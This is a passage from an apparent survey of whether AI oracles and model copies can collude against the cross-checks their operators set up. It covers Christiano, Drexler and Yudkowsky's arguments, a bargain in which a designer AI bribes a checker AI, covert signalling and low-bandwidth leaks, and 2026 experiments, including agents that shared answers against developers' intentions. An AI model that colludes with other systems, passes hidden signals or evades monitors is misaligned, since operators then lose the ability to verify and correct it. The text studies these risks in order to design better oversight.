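Even the external standard rules out collusion only when one member could gain by breaking it. Armstrong's two counterfactual oracles, for example, each do best by matching the other, so neither has any regret from joining in manipulation. Christiano's argument protects a cross-check only if the operators reward an oracle for exposing a shared lie and can tell when it has done so.

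### Learned agents and small decisions

Neural networks don't have convex losses. Christiano treats this as a separate difficulty and assumes that designers can find good solutions anyway. But he expects that training a flexible model for a very long time could produce parts that distort the training process to preserve themselves.

Christiano's main caveat is that even if gradient descent does not favour collusion itself, it might produce an agent that colludes. The simplest program that does well at many tasks might be a sophisticated agent whose decision theory lets it cooperate with others like it. In 2015, he saw little reason to expect this. He added that developers who trained such an agent would probably have lost control of its goals as well, which would be a larger problem. The caveat has more force now, since most of the models that Kundu and colleagues tested cooperated with a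 player described as identical to them.

Other training methods may also behave differently. Christiano suggested checking temporal difference learning, in which a program updates its estimates of value as it goes, though he saw no obvious danger in it. Q-learning, a method of this type, sometimes led Krueger and colleagues' short-sighted learner to cooperate with its later self.

He also suggests breaking decisions into small pieces. If an agent cares only about its next payoff, a separate, short-lived agent in effect makes each decision. A fifty-step plan then requires fifty such agents to collude, although each can do very little and none will be there to collect a later reward. This seems to rule out both commitments and repeated play, which is another reason for resets and separate rewards.

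But fifty runs of one program don't decide independently whether to collude. If they reason as the agents with the button might, each will treat its choice as linked to the others'. Christiano replies that designers influence how their systems make decisions and can pick a decision theory that ignores such links. Designers can also use other AIs to help find situations in which their systems would collude, then train the systems not to.

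He doesn't extend any of this to agents with long-term goals of their own. He agrees that people who combine several such agents should expect some compromise between the agents' goals.

### Drexler's conditions for collusion

Drexler starts from what makes any conspiracy easy or hard. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from the Future of Humanity Institute, lists five conditions that help collusion and five opposite ones that hinder it. He added a pair about communication when he reposted the argument in 2022. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) restates all six pairs:

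| Helps collusion | Hinders collusion |
|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants |
| The plan works even if some refuse | One refusal ruins the plan |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals |
| Free communication | Few and limited channels |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions that others mostly can't observe |
| Shared knowledge of these circumstances | Little shared knowledge of the situation |

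The idea predates the report. Drexler recalls describing it around 1990 to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who urged him to publish it. He says he regrets any confusion the delay caused. In 2022, he looked for a research community working on the problem and didn't find one. Interest has since grown, and *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) examines which of society's methods against human conspirators could carry over to AI.

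The first two conditions work together, because adding systems can help either the operators or the conspirators, depending on how the operators treat disagreement. Suppose each of several independent systems would join in a lie with probability 0.9. Five systems would all join 59% of the time, and twenty would all join only 12% of the time, so extra systems help the operators a good deal if one dissenting answer exposes the lie. If the operators follow the majority instead, the lie will succeed more than 99.99% of the time with twenty systems.

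This also answers a reader who pointed out that dictators keep their inner circles small for fear of a coup. A coup can succeed without everyone's support, so a larger circle gives the plotters more people to recruit, but a lie that needs every member's silence gets harder to keep as the circle grows.

Petrol stations in Germany provide evidence that isolation alone isn't enough to prevent collusion. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study by Assad and colleagues, which found that margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three sellers after stations adopted pricing software, although the programs had no explicit way to communicate. The sellers were few, and they could repeatedly see and respond to each other's prices. Drexler lists both conditions among those that help collusion.

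Drexler argues that engineers have ordinary reasons to want the conditions in the right-hand column. Someone who wants a good design will ask several different systems for proposals and use others to look for faults. A fixed model that answers unrelated questions makes each decision separately, without any history. Each system needs the information for its own task and can often do without the rest.

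Readers questioned how far real systems fit this picture. Language models share a lot of knowledge because they learn from much the same text, and many work over the internet, where it is hard to limit communication. Drexler replied that such cases show only that *some* arrangements fail. The claim that advanced AI systems will inevitably collude covers every possible arrangement, so a single one that works would refute it.

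Drexler is right about the logic, but his list only gives reasons to expect that a working arrangement exists. A laboratory would still have to build one and have grounds for believing that it worked, when the systems inside might be trying to hide its failure. One reader pointed out that people deciding what to research need to know how likely an approach is to succeed. Drexler accepted that, and said that arrangements of several systems should complement efforts to make each system trustworthy.

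He also considers the worst case, in which oracles deduce from very little information that others like them exist and use a decision theory that leads them to collude. He argues that oracles that clever would also deduce that the operators have built systems unlike them, including judges and competitors, and would see that joint deception was risky.

### Why Yudkowsky expects capable systems to cooperate

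Yudkowsky thinks the judges and competitors would join the collusion. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons for expecting advanced AI to end in disaster, he imagines a world with twenty superintelligences with different goals. He argues that the twenty would naturally cooperate with each other and leave humanity out.

He expanded the argument in a reply to Drexler later that year. If twenty minds much smarter than ours would all do better by cooperating, it is hubris to think we can set things up so that they betray each other. They may think of something the designers missed. They may not need a clever trick, since each can simulate a range of minds the others might have and cooperate if enough of those would cooperate too.

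*AGI Ruin* gives an example of collusion between AIs with different goals. An AI that secretly wants to fill the universe with paperclips checks designs from another that secretly wants to fill it with staples. Even without knowing what the checker wants, the designer can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its design. A checker that can verify this commitment has a strong reason to approve. A less exotic option is for the designer to hide in its design the code for a new superintelligence that the checker can see would divide the universe between them.

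A checker promised half the universe for approving the design doesn't need much confidence that the promise will be kept. If honest work would leave it with a thousandth of the universe, half is worth 500 times as much, so approving the design is the better choice if the promise has more than a 0.2% chance of being kept. But this assumes that the checker wants as much of the universe as it can get. A checker that cares only about its reward for the present answer wouldn't value a share of the universe later. Yudkowsky's argument therefore applies most strongly to the long-term agents that Christiano already excludes, and much of their disagreement is about whether developers can train very capable systems that aren't such agents.

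Yudkowsky says people can't join the bargain because each party has to predict, from how the others think, whether they will keep their side. Superintelligences could predict this about each other, but humans couldn't predict it about them. If humans could, they wouldn't need several AIs, because they could negotiate with one or build one they knew would cooperate.

A cross-check requires less of people than that. The software company can reward an oracle for pointing out the line of code that contains a hole without understanding the oracle's mind, as long as the company's engineers can confirm the hole once they know where to look. The oracle has to trust the company to give the reward, which is a much easier prediction. Cross-checking doesn't help with flaws that people couldn't recognise even when shown them.

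In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a response to *AGI Ruin*, Christiano doubts that reading each other's code will matter much to early cooperation between AIs. He expects their programs to be so messy that they have to judge each other from behaviour, with much the same tools that people use. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) adds that an AI may be unsure whether another is being deceptive about its own code. Isolated oracles have even less information about each other, unless they are copies.

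Christiano also thinks Yudkowsky concentrates too much on what AIs would want. Developers can use gradient descent to search for a system that raises compelling objections to another system's proposals, whatever its incentives. Even if AIs would like to cooperate with each other, the checks fail only if selecting for visible competition doesn't produce working critics.

*AGI Ruin* does support that second claim. A system that understands its situation can choose its outputs to deceive people, so good behaviour under observation proves little. A critic might point out every flaw its trainers can confirm and stay silent about the others. Christiano's method is convincing where people can recognise a good objection, and he thinks checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field.

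Yudkowsky conceded to Drexler that he had no formal proof and that some possible set of twenty superintelligences would contain a traitor. He could also believe that relatively weak systems trained by gradient descent would fail to cooperate. But he asked what anyone could do with those systems that would protect the world from stronger ones six months later. Drexler answered that systems Yudkowsky calls weak could still excel at bounded tasks such as engineering design, planning and simulated attacks, and that people could use them to build strong physical defences before dangerous systems arrive. By then they were arguing less about whether anyone can prevent collusion than about whether prevention would last long enough to be useful.

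Yudkowsky also objected that AIs set to catch each other's lies must think about minds and deception. He preferred a single AI that thinks about one engineering problem, with an alarm that ends the project if the AI begins to reason about minds at all. His objection counts against the AI critics and auditors in Drexler's proposal, but less against the 2012 cross-check, in which each oracle answers an ordinary technical question and does not need to know that the others exist.

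### Whether different goals make AIs enemies

Some readers of the exchange thought AIs with different goals would be natural enemies. If two AIs want to rebuild the universe in different ways, they can't both succeed. Any alliance between them would last only until one was strong enough to destroy the other.

This would prevent cooperation if the two were in a *constant-sum* game, where the payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome, so that neither player can gain unless the other loses. But people might switch both AIs off:

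| Outcome | First AI | Second AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI gets the universe | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second AI gets the universe | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| People switch both off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The AIs' combined payoff differs between outcomes, so the game isn't constant-sum. Both AIs would rather defeat the people and toss a coin for the universe, a gamble worth 0.5 to each, than be switched off. Yudkowsky endorsed this answer.

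The reader who had made the argument replied that somebody always wins, so humanity should count as a third player with its own payoff. The payoffs then add up to 1 in every row. But a constant sum among three players doesn't stop two of them from ganging up on the third. If each has a one-in-three chance of winning, any two can raise their chances to one in two by removing the other. The outcome depends on which two join forces. The reader thought that an alliance between people and an AI was as likely as one between two AIs, and more likely if some AIs partly shared human values. Yudkowsky thinks people make poor allies for an AI because people can't predict what it will do.

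The fear of later betrayal can still break up an alliance between unequal partners. Suppose winning the final struggle is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. If the weaker AI expects to lose nine times in ten, joining the stronger one is worth only 0.1 to it. That is better than nothing, but if people could credibly offer it 0.2 for exposing the plot, it should accept. Its reason to inform on the other AI thus comes from its weak position and a believable offer, rather than from a difference in goals.

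Designers might try to give two AIs exactly opposite goals. Yudkowsky accepts that at least one of them might then have a reason to betray the other, but thinks that setting such goals takes far more control than current methods provide. Reversing the sign of a reward is easy, as his opponent in the discussion pointed out, but a trained model may not adopt the goal that its reward describes. Christiano lists nearly opposed goals among his reasons for optimism, but acknowledges that two learners in a zero-sum contest may both be able to score well by changing the set-up of the contest. Hudson's rival predictors have a similar weakness, since they lose nothing by lying together.

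### Pairs and large ensembles

David Dalrymple, another AI safety researcher, partly agrees with each side. He accepts Drexler's argument that designers can make collusion very unlikely, but thinks this takes careful design and a large ensemble of systems. He also agrees with Yudkowsky that in an unconstrained two-player game, such as a debate between two AIs, the probability of collusion approaches 1 as the players become more capable.

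Using many systems isn't enough to prevent collusion. In the earlier example, twenty systems that would each join a lie with probability 0.9 all joined 12% of the time. If greater capability raised that probability to 0.99, all twenty would join 82% of the time, and at 0.999 they would all join 98% of the time. A large ensemble stays safe only if its design keeps some members unlikely to join, however capable they become.

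Dalrymple also relies on methods in which a clever AI can affect how fast an answer arrives but not whether it is correct. One example is an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. The company could use one to find out whether any input makes a routine write outside its own memory. An AI would suggest which cases to examine first, and the solver would work through the logic. A hostile AI could make the search take too long to finish, but it couldn't make a sound solver certify a faulty routine. Several AIs would have little to gain by colluding, because their bad suggestions would still only slow the search. The method requires the company to state in logic what counts as a hole, which rules out many of the questions people would bring to an oracle.

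### Resets, copies and variants on Drexler's list

Drexler's conditions also give a way to compare the arrangements that oracle designers have proposed:

| Condition that hinders collusion | One oracle, reset each time | Identical copies | Diverse variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many participants | Poor: one program throughout | Poor: one program throughout | Good |
| One refusal ruins the plan | Little help: runs tend to agree | Little help: copies tend to agree | Good if operators act on one dissent |
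| Different histories and goals | Poor | Poor | Good if the differences are real |
| Limited communication | Good if nobody pastes answers back | Good if isolated | Good if isolated |
| Single, unobserved decisions | Good | Only with resets | Only with resets |
| Little shared knowledge | Mixed: forgets events, keeps training | Poor | Mixed: training data often overlap |

Resets work best against collusion that depends on repeated interaction. An oracle that can't remember what the others did last week can't reward or punish them for it, which rules out tit-for-tat. Drexler made the same connection in 2019, when he described fixed systems as "memory-free" and their answers as single decisions. But resets don't prevent cooperation that depends on the oracles' similarity to one another.

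Identical copies lack the differences that make collusion harder, which also weakens the protection gained from using many of them. Drexler accepts that, for some purposes, all copies of a system must count as a single source of information.

Variants that operators also reset score best, although the table can overstate their advantage. Models from different companies share many of their mistakes, and Drexler's conditions include differences in goals and situation as well as in code. Operators can create some of these differences by giving one system the job of finding faults in another's work. It is harder to limit what systems know about their circumstances when all of them were trained on text about AI safety, possibly including Drexler's list.

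Drexler thinks some constraints can work even on copies. Without a channel between them, copies can't coordinate on anything that depends on new information only one of them has. Without a shared clock, they can't time their actions to coincide. Operators can also restore a copy from a saved state, ask it many versions of a question, and look for answers that change in ways only an intention to deceive would explain.

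## Experiments with isolated copies of language models

Copies that cannot communicate may still coordinate by using what they already share. Researchers have begun to measure how much isolated copies of language models can coordinate by having them play simple games.

Suppose two copies of the company's oracle both call a faulty routine safe. They may have the same habits, so that each would have given this answer regardless of the other. Each may have worked out what the other would answer. Or both may want the routine to pass. Operators can measure habits in advance and limit what each copy knows about the others. Copies with a goal of their own are harder to study because they may behave well whenever they are being tested.

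### Two copies compared with two people

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models and 301 people to name things like a city, a colour or a positive number. Some players only had to give a valid answer. Others played for a reward, either for matching an unseen partner's answer or for giving a different one. Each model answered each of the twelve questions 50 times under each set of instructions, with no memory of its other answers. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

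| | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Reward for differing | 4% | 27% | 8% |

Much of the agreement between copies is habit, since they matched 58% of the time even when matching earned no reward. But the models also changed their answers when matching was rewarded. Asked for any positive number, they chose 1 only 5.8% of the time without the reward and 78.8% of the time with it. They also chose E, the most common letter in English, more often. These changes suggest that the models were choosing answers that would stand out to someone else.

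Habit may explain less than the table suggests, because only the players with a reward at stake were told to think thoroughly. When Ballestero and colleagues added that instruction to the first condition, agreement between copies fell from 57% to 45% in the 14 models still available.

Trying to match didn't always help. Two copies of Claude 4 Sonnet agreed 89% of the time when any answer would do and 79% when they were trying to agree. The rewards hardly affected Gemma 3 27B, whose copies matched 92% of the time in both of these conditions and 93% when rewarded for differing.

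In the earlier example, an oracle gains 1 point if its lie matches the other oracle's and loses 10 if it doesn't, so lying is worthwhile only if the chance of a match is above about 91%. At the average match rate of 72%, the oracle would lose about 2 points per lie on average. Only Gemma's copies matched often enough to make lying worthwhile, and only barely. But the players had a huge number of cities and numbers to choose from, and matching would be much easier on a question with few possible false answers.

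The models did much worse than people when the reward was for giving different answers, a condition relevant to plans in which copies must take different roles. They could have done better. When Ballestero and colleagues had them list up to 100 valid answers and then choose one at random, two copies matched only 12% of the time. In the main experiment, the models' written reasoning often mentioned the need for an obscure answer, but two copies tended to think of the same one.

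### What stands out to a model

Operators can more easily prevent copies from agreeing if they know what the agreement depends on. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models the questions from an earlier study of people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, 14 from each city. Players saw a fixed list of options for each question and had to pick one, guess what another player would pick, or try to choose the same option as the other player. The main results pool several open models from the Llama, Qwen and gpt-oss families, so they mostly concern variants rather than identical copies.

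The researchers measured coordination with

score = number of options × chance that two players choose the same one.

Random choice gives a score of 1. With five options, a score of 3 means that two players match 60% of the time.

The models scored higher than people when simply picking, which again suggests habit. Their lead shrank when they had to guess or coordinate. They remained competitive on the Amsterdam questions, but people clearly beat them on the Nottingham ones. On those questions, people drew on several kinds of cue, including cultural ones, while the models tended to choose options that were central in some way. When asked for the option most culturally relevant to people, the models matched or beat people. Models from the same family coordinated much better than a mixed group.

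Aharon and colleagues ran gpt-oss at low, medium and high reasoning effort and found that higher effort brought no clear gain and sometimes made results worse. The larger version often wrote a long argument and then chose the first option on the list. Because the researchers had shuffled the lists, the first option varied between runs.

Operators can easily guard against that failure in a cross-check by giving each oracle the same options in a different order, with different labels. Lies that depend on position or labelling will then usually fail to match, with little effect on honest oracles. This wouldn't stop copies from agreeing on a lie that stands out because of its content, such as the answer the company's managers hope to hear.

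### Understanding a copy's message

In those games, the copies only had to make the same choice. In *For Your Eyes Only*, Shirnin and Kudelya (2026) tested whether one copy could pass a fact to another that had none of its memory. The sender received two words, such as "vessel" and "hotel", learned which was the target, and wrote a description of each. A separate copy of the same model read the descriptions and tried to name the target.

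The researchers used 300 pairs of words and ran each pair twice, with the target switched the second time. A model got credit for a pair only if the receiver was right both times, so always choosing the first word would score zero and random guessing would score 25% on average. The seven models scored between 69% and 100%, and five scored above 90%.

The high scores are less surprising than they look, because the sender was free to write "this is the target" and many senders did something similar. When Shirnin and Kudelya told senders to avoid signals that an ordinary reader would notice, most models did much worse, but one still scored almost perfectly. Models also coordinated better with copies of themselves than with models of another architecture, which suggests that the ability comes partly from shared habits and not just from general skill at writing and reading hints.

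Both copies knew the rules and had instructions to succeed, so the experiment measures an ability but doesn't show whether an oracle would use it against its operators. It also doesn't test whether a receiver can tell that a copy of itself wrote the text, because the receiver only has to find the target.

### From 2 copies to 128

A company may run far more than two copies. Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) studied groups of up to 128 in *More than Independent*. They based their game on two incidents from 2026 in which AI agents exchanged information through an internal package registry and a public wiki against their developers' intentions.

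In the game, every copy takes the same four-question quiz and has private notes with two of the answers. Half of the copies have the answers to questions 1 and 3, and the other half have those to questions 2 and 4. The answers are random numbers, so no model can know them from training. All the copies can read and write on one wiki, but it has no search function or list of pages, so a copy has to type a page's exact title to read it. A copy can find a missing answer only if another copy has written it under a title that both thought of. The instructions forbid sharing answers and don't mention that the other players are copies.

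Tan and colleagues measured how often a copy that lacked an answer found it on a page and used it. The average rate across five models was 17% with 2 copies, 39% with 16 and 56% with 128. With 128 copies, the rate ranged from 13% for Qwen3-32B to 93% for Gemma 3 27B.

Shared habits explain most of the rise in small groups. Let *π* be the chance that one copy with the answer has written it under the title that a searching copy will try, *h* the number of copies that have the answer, and *u* the chance that the searching copy uses what it finds. If the copies act independently and nobody posts guesses, the searching copy succeeds with probability

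*u* × [1 − (1 − *π*)ʰ].

If *π* is 0.1 and *u* is 1, this gives 10% when one copy has the answer and 57% when eight do. But *π* differs between searching copies, because some try common titles and others try titles that no other copy uses. Tan and colleagues measured these quantities in pairs, allowed for guesses, and predicted the results for groups of 4 to 16 copies with a typical error of about 2 percentage points.

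In larger groups, most of the models exchanged more answers than their behavior in pairs would suggest. Tan and colleagues use the term *default salience* for what stands out to a copy before it has seen anything from the others. In a large group, copies also respond to *precedent*, or what others have visibly done. To test this, the researchers showed pairs of Gemma copies a real page from a 64-copy game. The share of copies that then posted an answer they held rose from 20% to 63%, close to the 67% in the large group.

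The Gemma copies posted more often after reading answers about a different state than after reading the answer they had needed, so they didn't seem to be reciprocating help. Tan and colleagues conclude that the copies learned from the page what copies normally do there. Precedent had a different effect on Qwen3-8B, whose copies sometimes stopped using the wiki after finding only their own note on a page. This happened less often in large groups.

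The difference matters to operators because isolation can remove precedent but not default salience. Oracles that never see each other's answers have no precedent to follow, but a shared archive of old answers would give them one.

Copies exchanged fewer answers when the models were mixed. Two copies of Gemma chose the same title 64% of the time and two copies of Qwen3-8B 30% of the time, but one of each did so only about 5% of the time. All 11 mixtures of the two models exchanged fewer answers than the average of the single-model groups, weighted by each model's share of the copies. In evenly split groups, the gap was 15 points with 4 copies but only 6 with 16. Copies of the same model kept finding each other's pages, much as if the other model weren't there. If operators add variants to a large set of copies, the original copies can therefore still coordinate as well as before, and the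 variants help only if operators act on their dissent.

The researchers also asked three models whether they had written particular notes. Gemma attributed to itself 37% of the notes written by its own model and 19% of those written by the other two. Qwen3-8B attributed nearly every note to itself, whichever model had written it. The copies evidently didn't need to recognise each other to reach agreement.

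The rule against sharing lowered the rate of exchange in eight of the 14 models compared in groups of 16, but it didn't reliably prevent the exchange. More capable models didn't exchange more. The study covers one kind of quiz, and its largest groups included only open models with up to 32 billion parameters.

The copies had a use for the answers, so this behaviour was more than a coincidence of shared preferences. But they were trying to do well in a quiz, and no copy had the job of checking another. Tan and colleagues cite earlier work that is closer to the oracle problem, including a study of whether a copy that writes code and a copy that reviews it can agree on a signal that lets flawed code pass. In such experiments, researchers give the models the goal of getting past the check. The results show whether copies with that goal could succeed, but don't explain how a model would come to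 have it.

### When a very small leak is enough

One response to leaks between systems is to limit how much information the channel can carry. Lampson recommended this for channels that designers couldn't remove, such as the bill that a service sends to its owner. Schroeder de Witt argues in a June 2026 note that this protects much less when the parties are strategic.

He defines the *strategic confinement problem* as the confinement problem for communicating parties that can reason strategically and share resources for coordination, such as Schelling points. His main claim is that, in this setting, limiting how much information leaks does not necessarily limit how much harm the leak can do.

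Suppose a bank's customer record holds 10,000 bits, and the bill can carry one bit. An ordinary program that leaks by accident would reveal an arbitrary fragment. A strategic service could choose the most damaging fact, such as whether the customer is about to default on a loan, and so do most of the damage that leaking the whole record would do. If the owner can also work out which fact matters most, the owner and the service don't have to agree beforehand on what the bit means.

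According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on leakage also limits harm if at least one of three things is true:

1. The sender isn't strategic.
2. The parties don't share enough for one harmful fact to stand out to both.
3. The channel carries less information than the most harmful fact contains.

Narrowing the channel is one way to meet the third condition. It works well when harm requires many bits, but badly for a yes-or-no fact. If one customer in a hundred is about to default, the answer for each customer contains only about 0.08 bits on average, so the channel would have to carry less than that.

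This is arguably just compression, which Lampson's analysis already allows for. Schroeder de Witt accepts that the parties are in effect using a codebook they already share, but he considers it new that they choose what to send by how much harm it will do.

He thinks learned systems such as language models have this problem in practice. Nobody can write down everything they will do, and an outsider generally can't predict the conventions they picked up in training. He also expects that greater capability will help the agents more than the people watching them, because better monitoring mainly limits the flow of information.

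The note reports no experiments, but Ballestero and colleagues' experiments bear on its second condition. In their games, the same things stood out to two copies far more often than to two people. Variants come closer to meeting the condition, though two different models still matched more often than people did.

The argument also applies to low-bandwidth oracles, whose designers try to allow only messages too short to cause an escape. If several such oracles can see each other's answers, one may use a single "yes" to signal to another which of two plans to follow. This is another reason to hide each oracle's answers from the others.

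### Telling a model that it faces a copy

Copies with shared habits can coordinate without thinking about each other, but to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, they would have to consider that their choices are linked. Most of the models Kundu and colleagues tested did so when told that the other player made decisions in much the same way.

When the researchers didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. This is good news for operators who don't tell their oracles about each other. But some models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.20, cooperated at least sometimes when told only that a similarity score existed but wasn't available.

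A judging model searched the models' written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Arguments about getting the most points for oneself were common throughout, while concern for the players' joint welfare was mostly absent. Superrational arguments became more common as the stated similarity rose, and appeared in up to 96% of the reasoning. This suggests that the models cooperated largely for selfish reasons and didn't need a shared goal.

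Kundu and colleagues also had models judge how similar they were to each other. Each model read another's answers and reasoning on a set of test questions and gave a similarity score. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions, the models rated each other as highly similar even though their answers often differed. They then played the prisoner's dilemma knowing only the score. Mutual defection gave each model 1 point and mutual cooperation gave each 2. The models averaged 1.02 points when the score was based on how often their answers matched and 1.62 when it was based on their own ratings. Variants that can read each other's reasoning may therefore cooperate more than their actual similarity warrants.

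Other experiments found smaller or less regular effects. In Ballestero and colleagues' games, telling a model that its partner was an identical copy raised agreement by only 1.7 points when matching was rewarded and lowered it by 2 points when differing was rewarded. The models mentioned copies more often in their reasoning, but their answers were already so alike that this made little difference.

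Tan and colleagues told Gemma either that the other players were "instances of the same agent" or that they were copies of it with the same weights. The second description raised the exchange of answers by 18 points in groups of four, but by less than 5 points in groups of 16 or more. They traced most of this decline to the stated number of players. In a follow-up with groups of four, Gemma responded much less to being told about copies when the instructions claimed that there were 64 players.

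Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, used a 20-round game for two players. In each round, each player receives 10 points and decides how many to put into a common pot. The pot grows by 60%, and the players share it equally. Each point a player puts in returns only 0.8 points to that player, so a selfish player should keep everything. But if the other player always matches the contribution, each point returns 1.6.

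The researchers told four models that they were playing either "another AI agent" or themselves. In the first experiment, this changed contributions by up to about 4 points out of 10. Models instructed to be selfish generally gave more when told they were playing themselves, as superrational reasoning would suggest. But most models instructed to serve the common good gave less, which superrational reasoning doesn't explain.

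The differences shrank, and some changed direction, when the instructions were reworded and the models were no longer reminded of their opponent's name each round. In both of these experiments, models told they were playing themselves were really playing a different model. When four true copies of Claude Sonnet 4 played together with instructions to serve the common good, they contributed up to about 2.5 points more if they knew they were playing copies. Only about half of the comparisons in the three experiments were statistically significant. The models rarely mentioned playing themselves in their reasoning, so Long and Teplica could not say why being told this affected their play.

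### What models recommend in Newcomb's problem

Researchers also ask models directly about cases where a choice is evidence of what someone else has done. The best-known case is Newcomb's problem. A clear box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains either $1 million or nothing. The player can take both boxes or only the closed one. A very reliable predictor has put the million in the closed box only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone. A causal reasoner takes both boxes, because the money is already in place. Evidential and functional reasoners take only the closed box.

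The LessWrong post *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports an informal exploration in which all the major models recommended taking one box in Newcomb's problem. One explanation it offers is that the models learned this answer from people who discuss decision theory online. If so, their agreement could be a shared habit picked up in training.

More systematic tests have had similar results. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, in which more capable models tended to have attitudes more favourable to evidential decision theory. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues had found the same trend in 2025. If the trend continues, operators can't expect future oracles to ignore the link between their choices and their copies' choices unless developers train them to.

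But a model's opinion about a puzzle may not predict what it does. In Kundu and colleagues' game, most models cooperated only after the researchers pointed out the similarity.

### Repeated games and prices

Models that defect in a single game may cooperate when they expect to meet again. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play 38 kinds of game against each other and against fixed strategies. The models were about equally good at coordination games, but how often they cooperated in repeated prisoner's dilemmas ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

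The last round helps separate reasoning about the future from a habit of cooperating, because no player can retaliate after it. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine of ten and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but it may also not have applied the argument for defecting at the end. Resets should work well against cooperation like Gemini's, but less well against cooperation that doesn't depend on future interaction.

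Operators can't assume that a new version will behave like the old one. Among OpenAI's smaller models, cooperation fell from 50% to 1.5% over successive releases, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8% to 57%.

Price-setting is the case where collusion most obviously harms others, since two shops that both keep their prices high gain at their customers' expense. Affonso notes that pricing programs based on Q-learning have learned to collude without anyone programming them to. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), by Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer, found that language models acting as sellers also soon settled on prices above the competitive level, without being told to collude. Harmless-looking changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went.

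Fish and colleagues found that worry about starting a price war was part of the reason. The sellers were reasoning about how a rival would respond, but their goal was the one the researchers had given them, profit. They didn't need to want to cheat customers or evade a regulator.

Each round, those sellers could see each other's past prices and respond to them. Oracles that keep their memory and read each other's reports are in much the same position. If the company rewards them for reports that please its managers, each may learn not to point out the others' mistakes.
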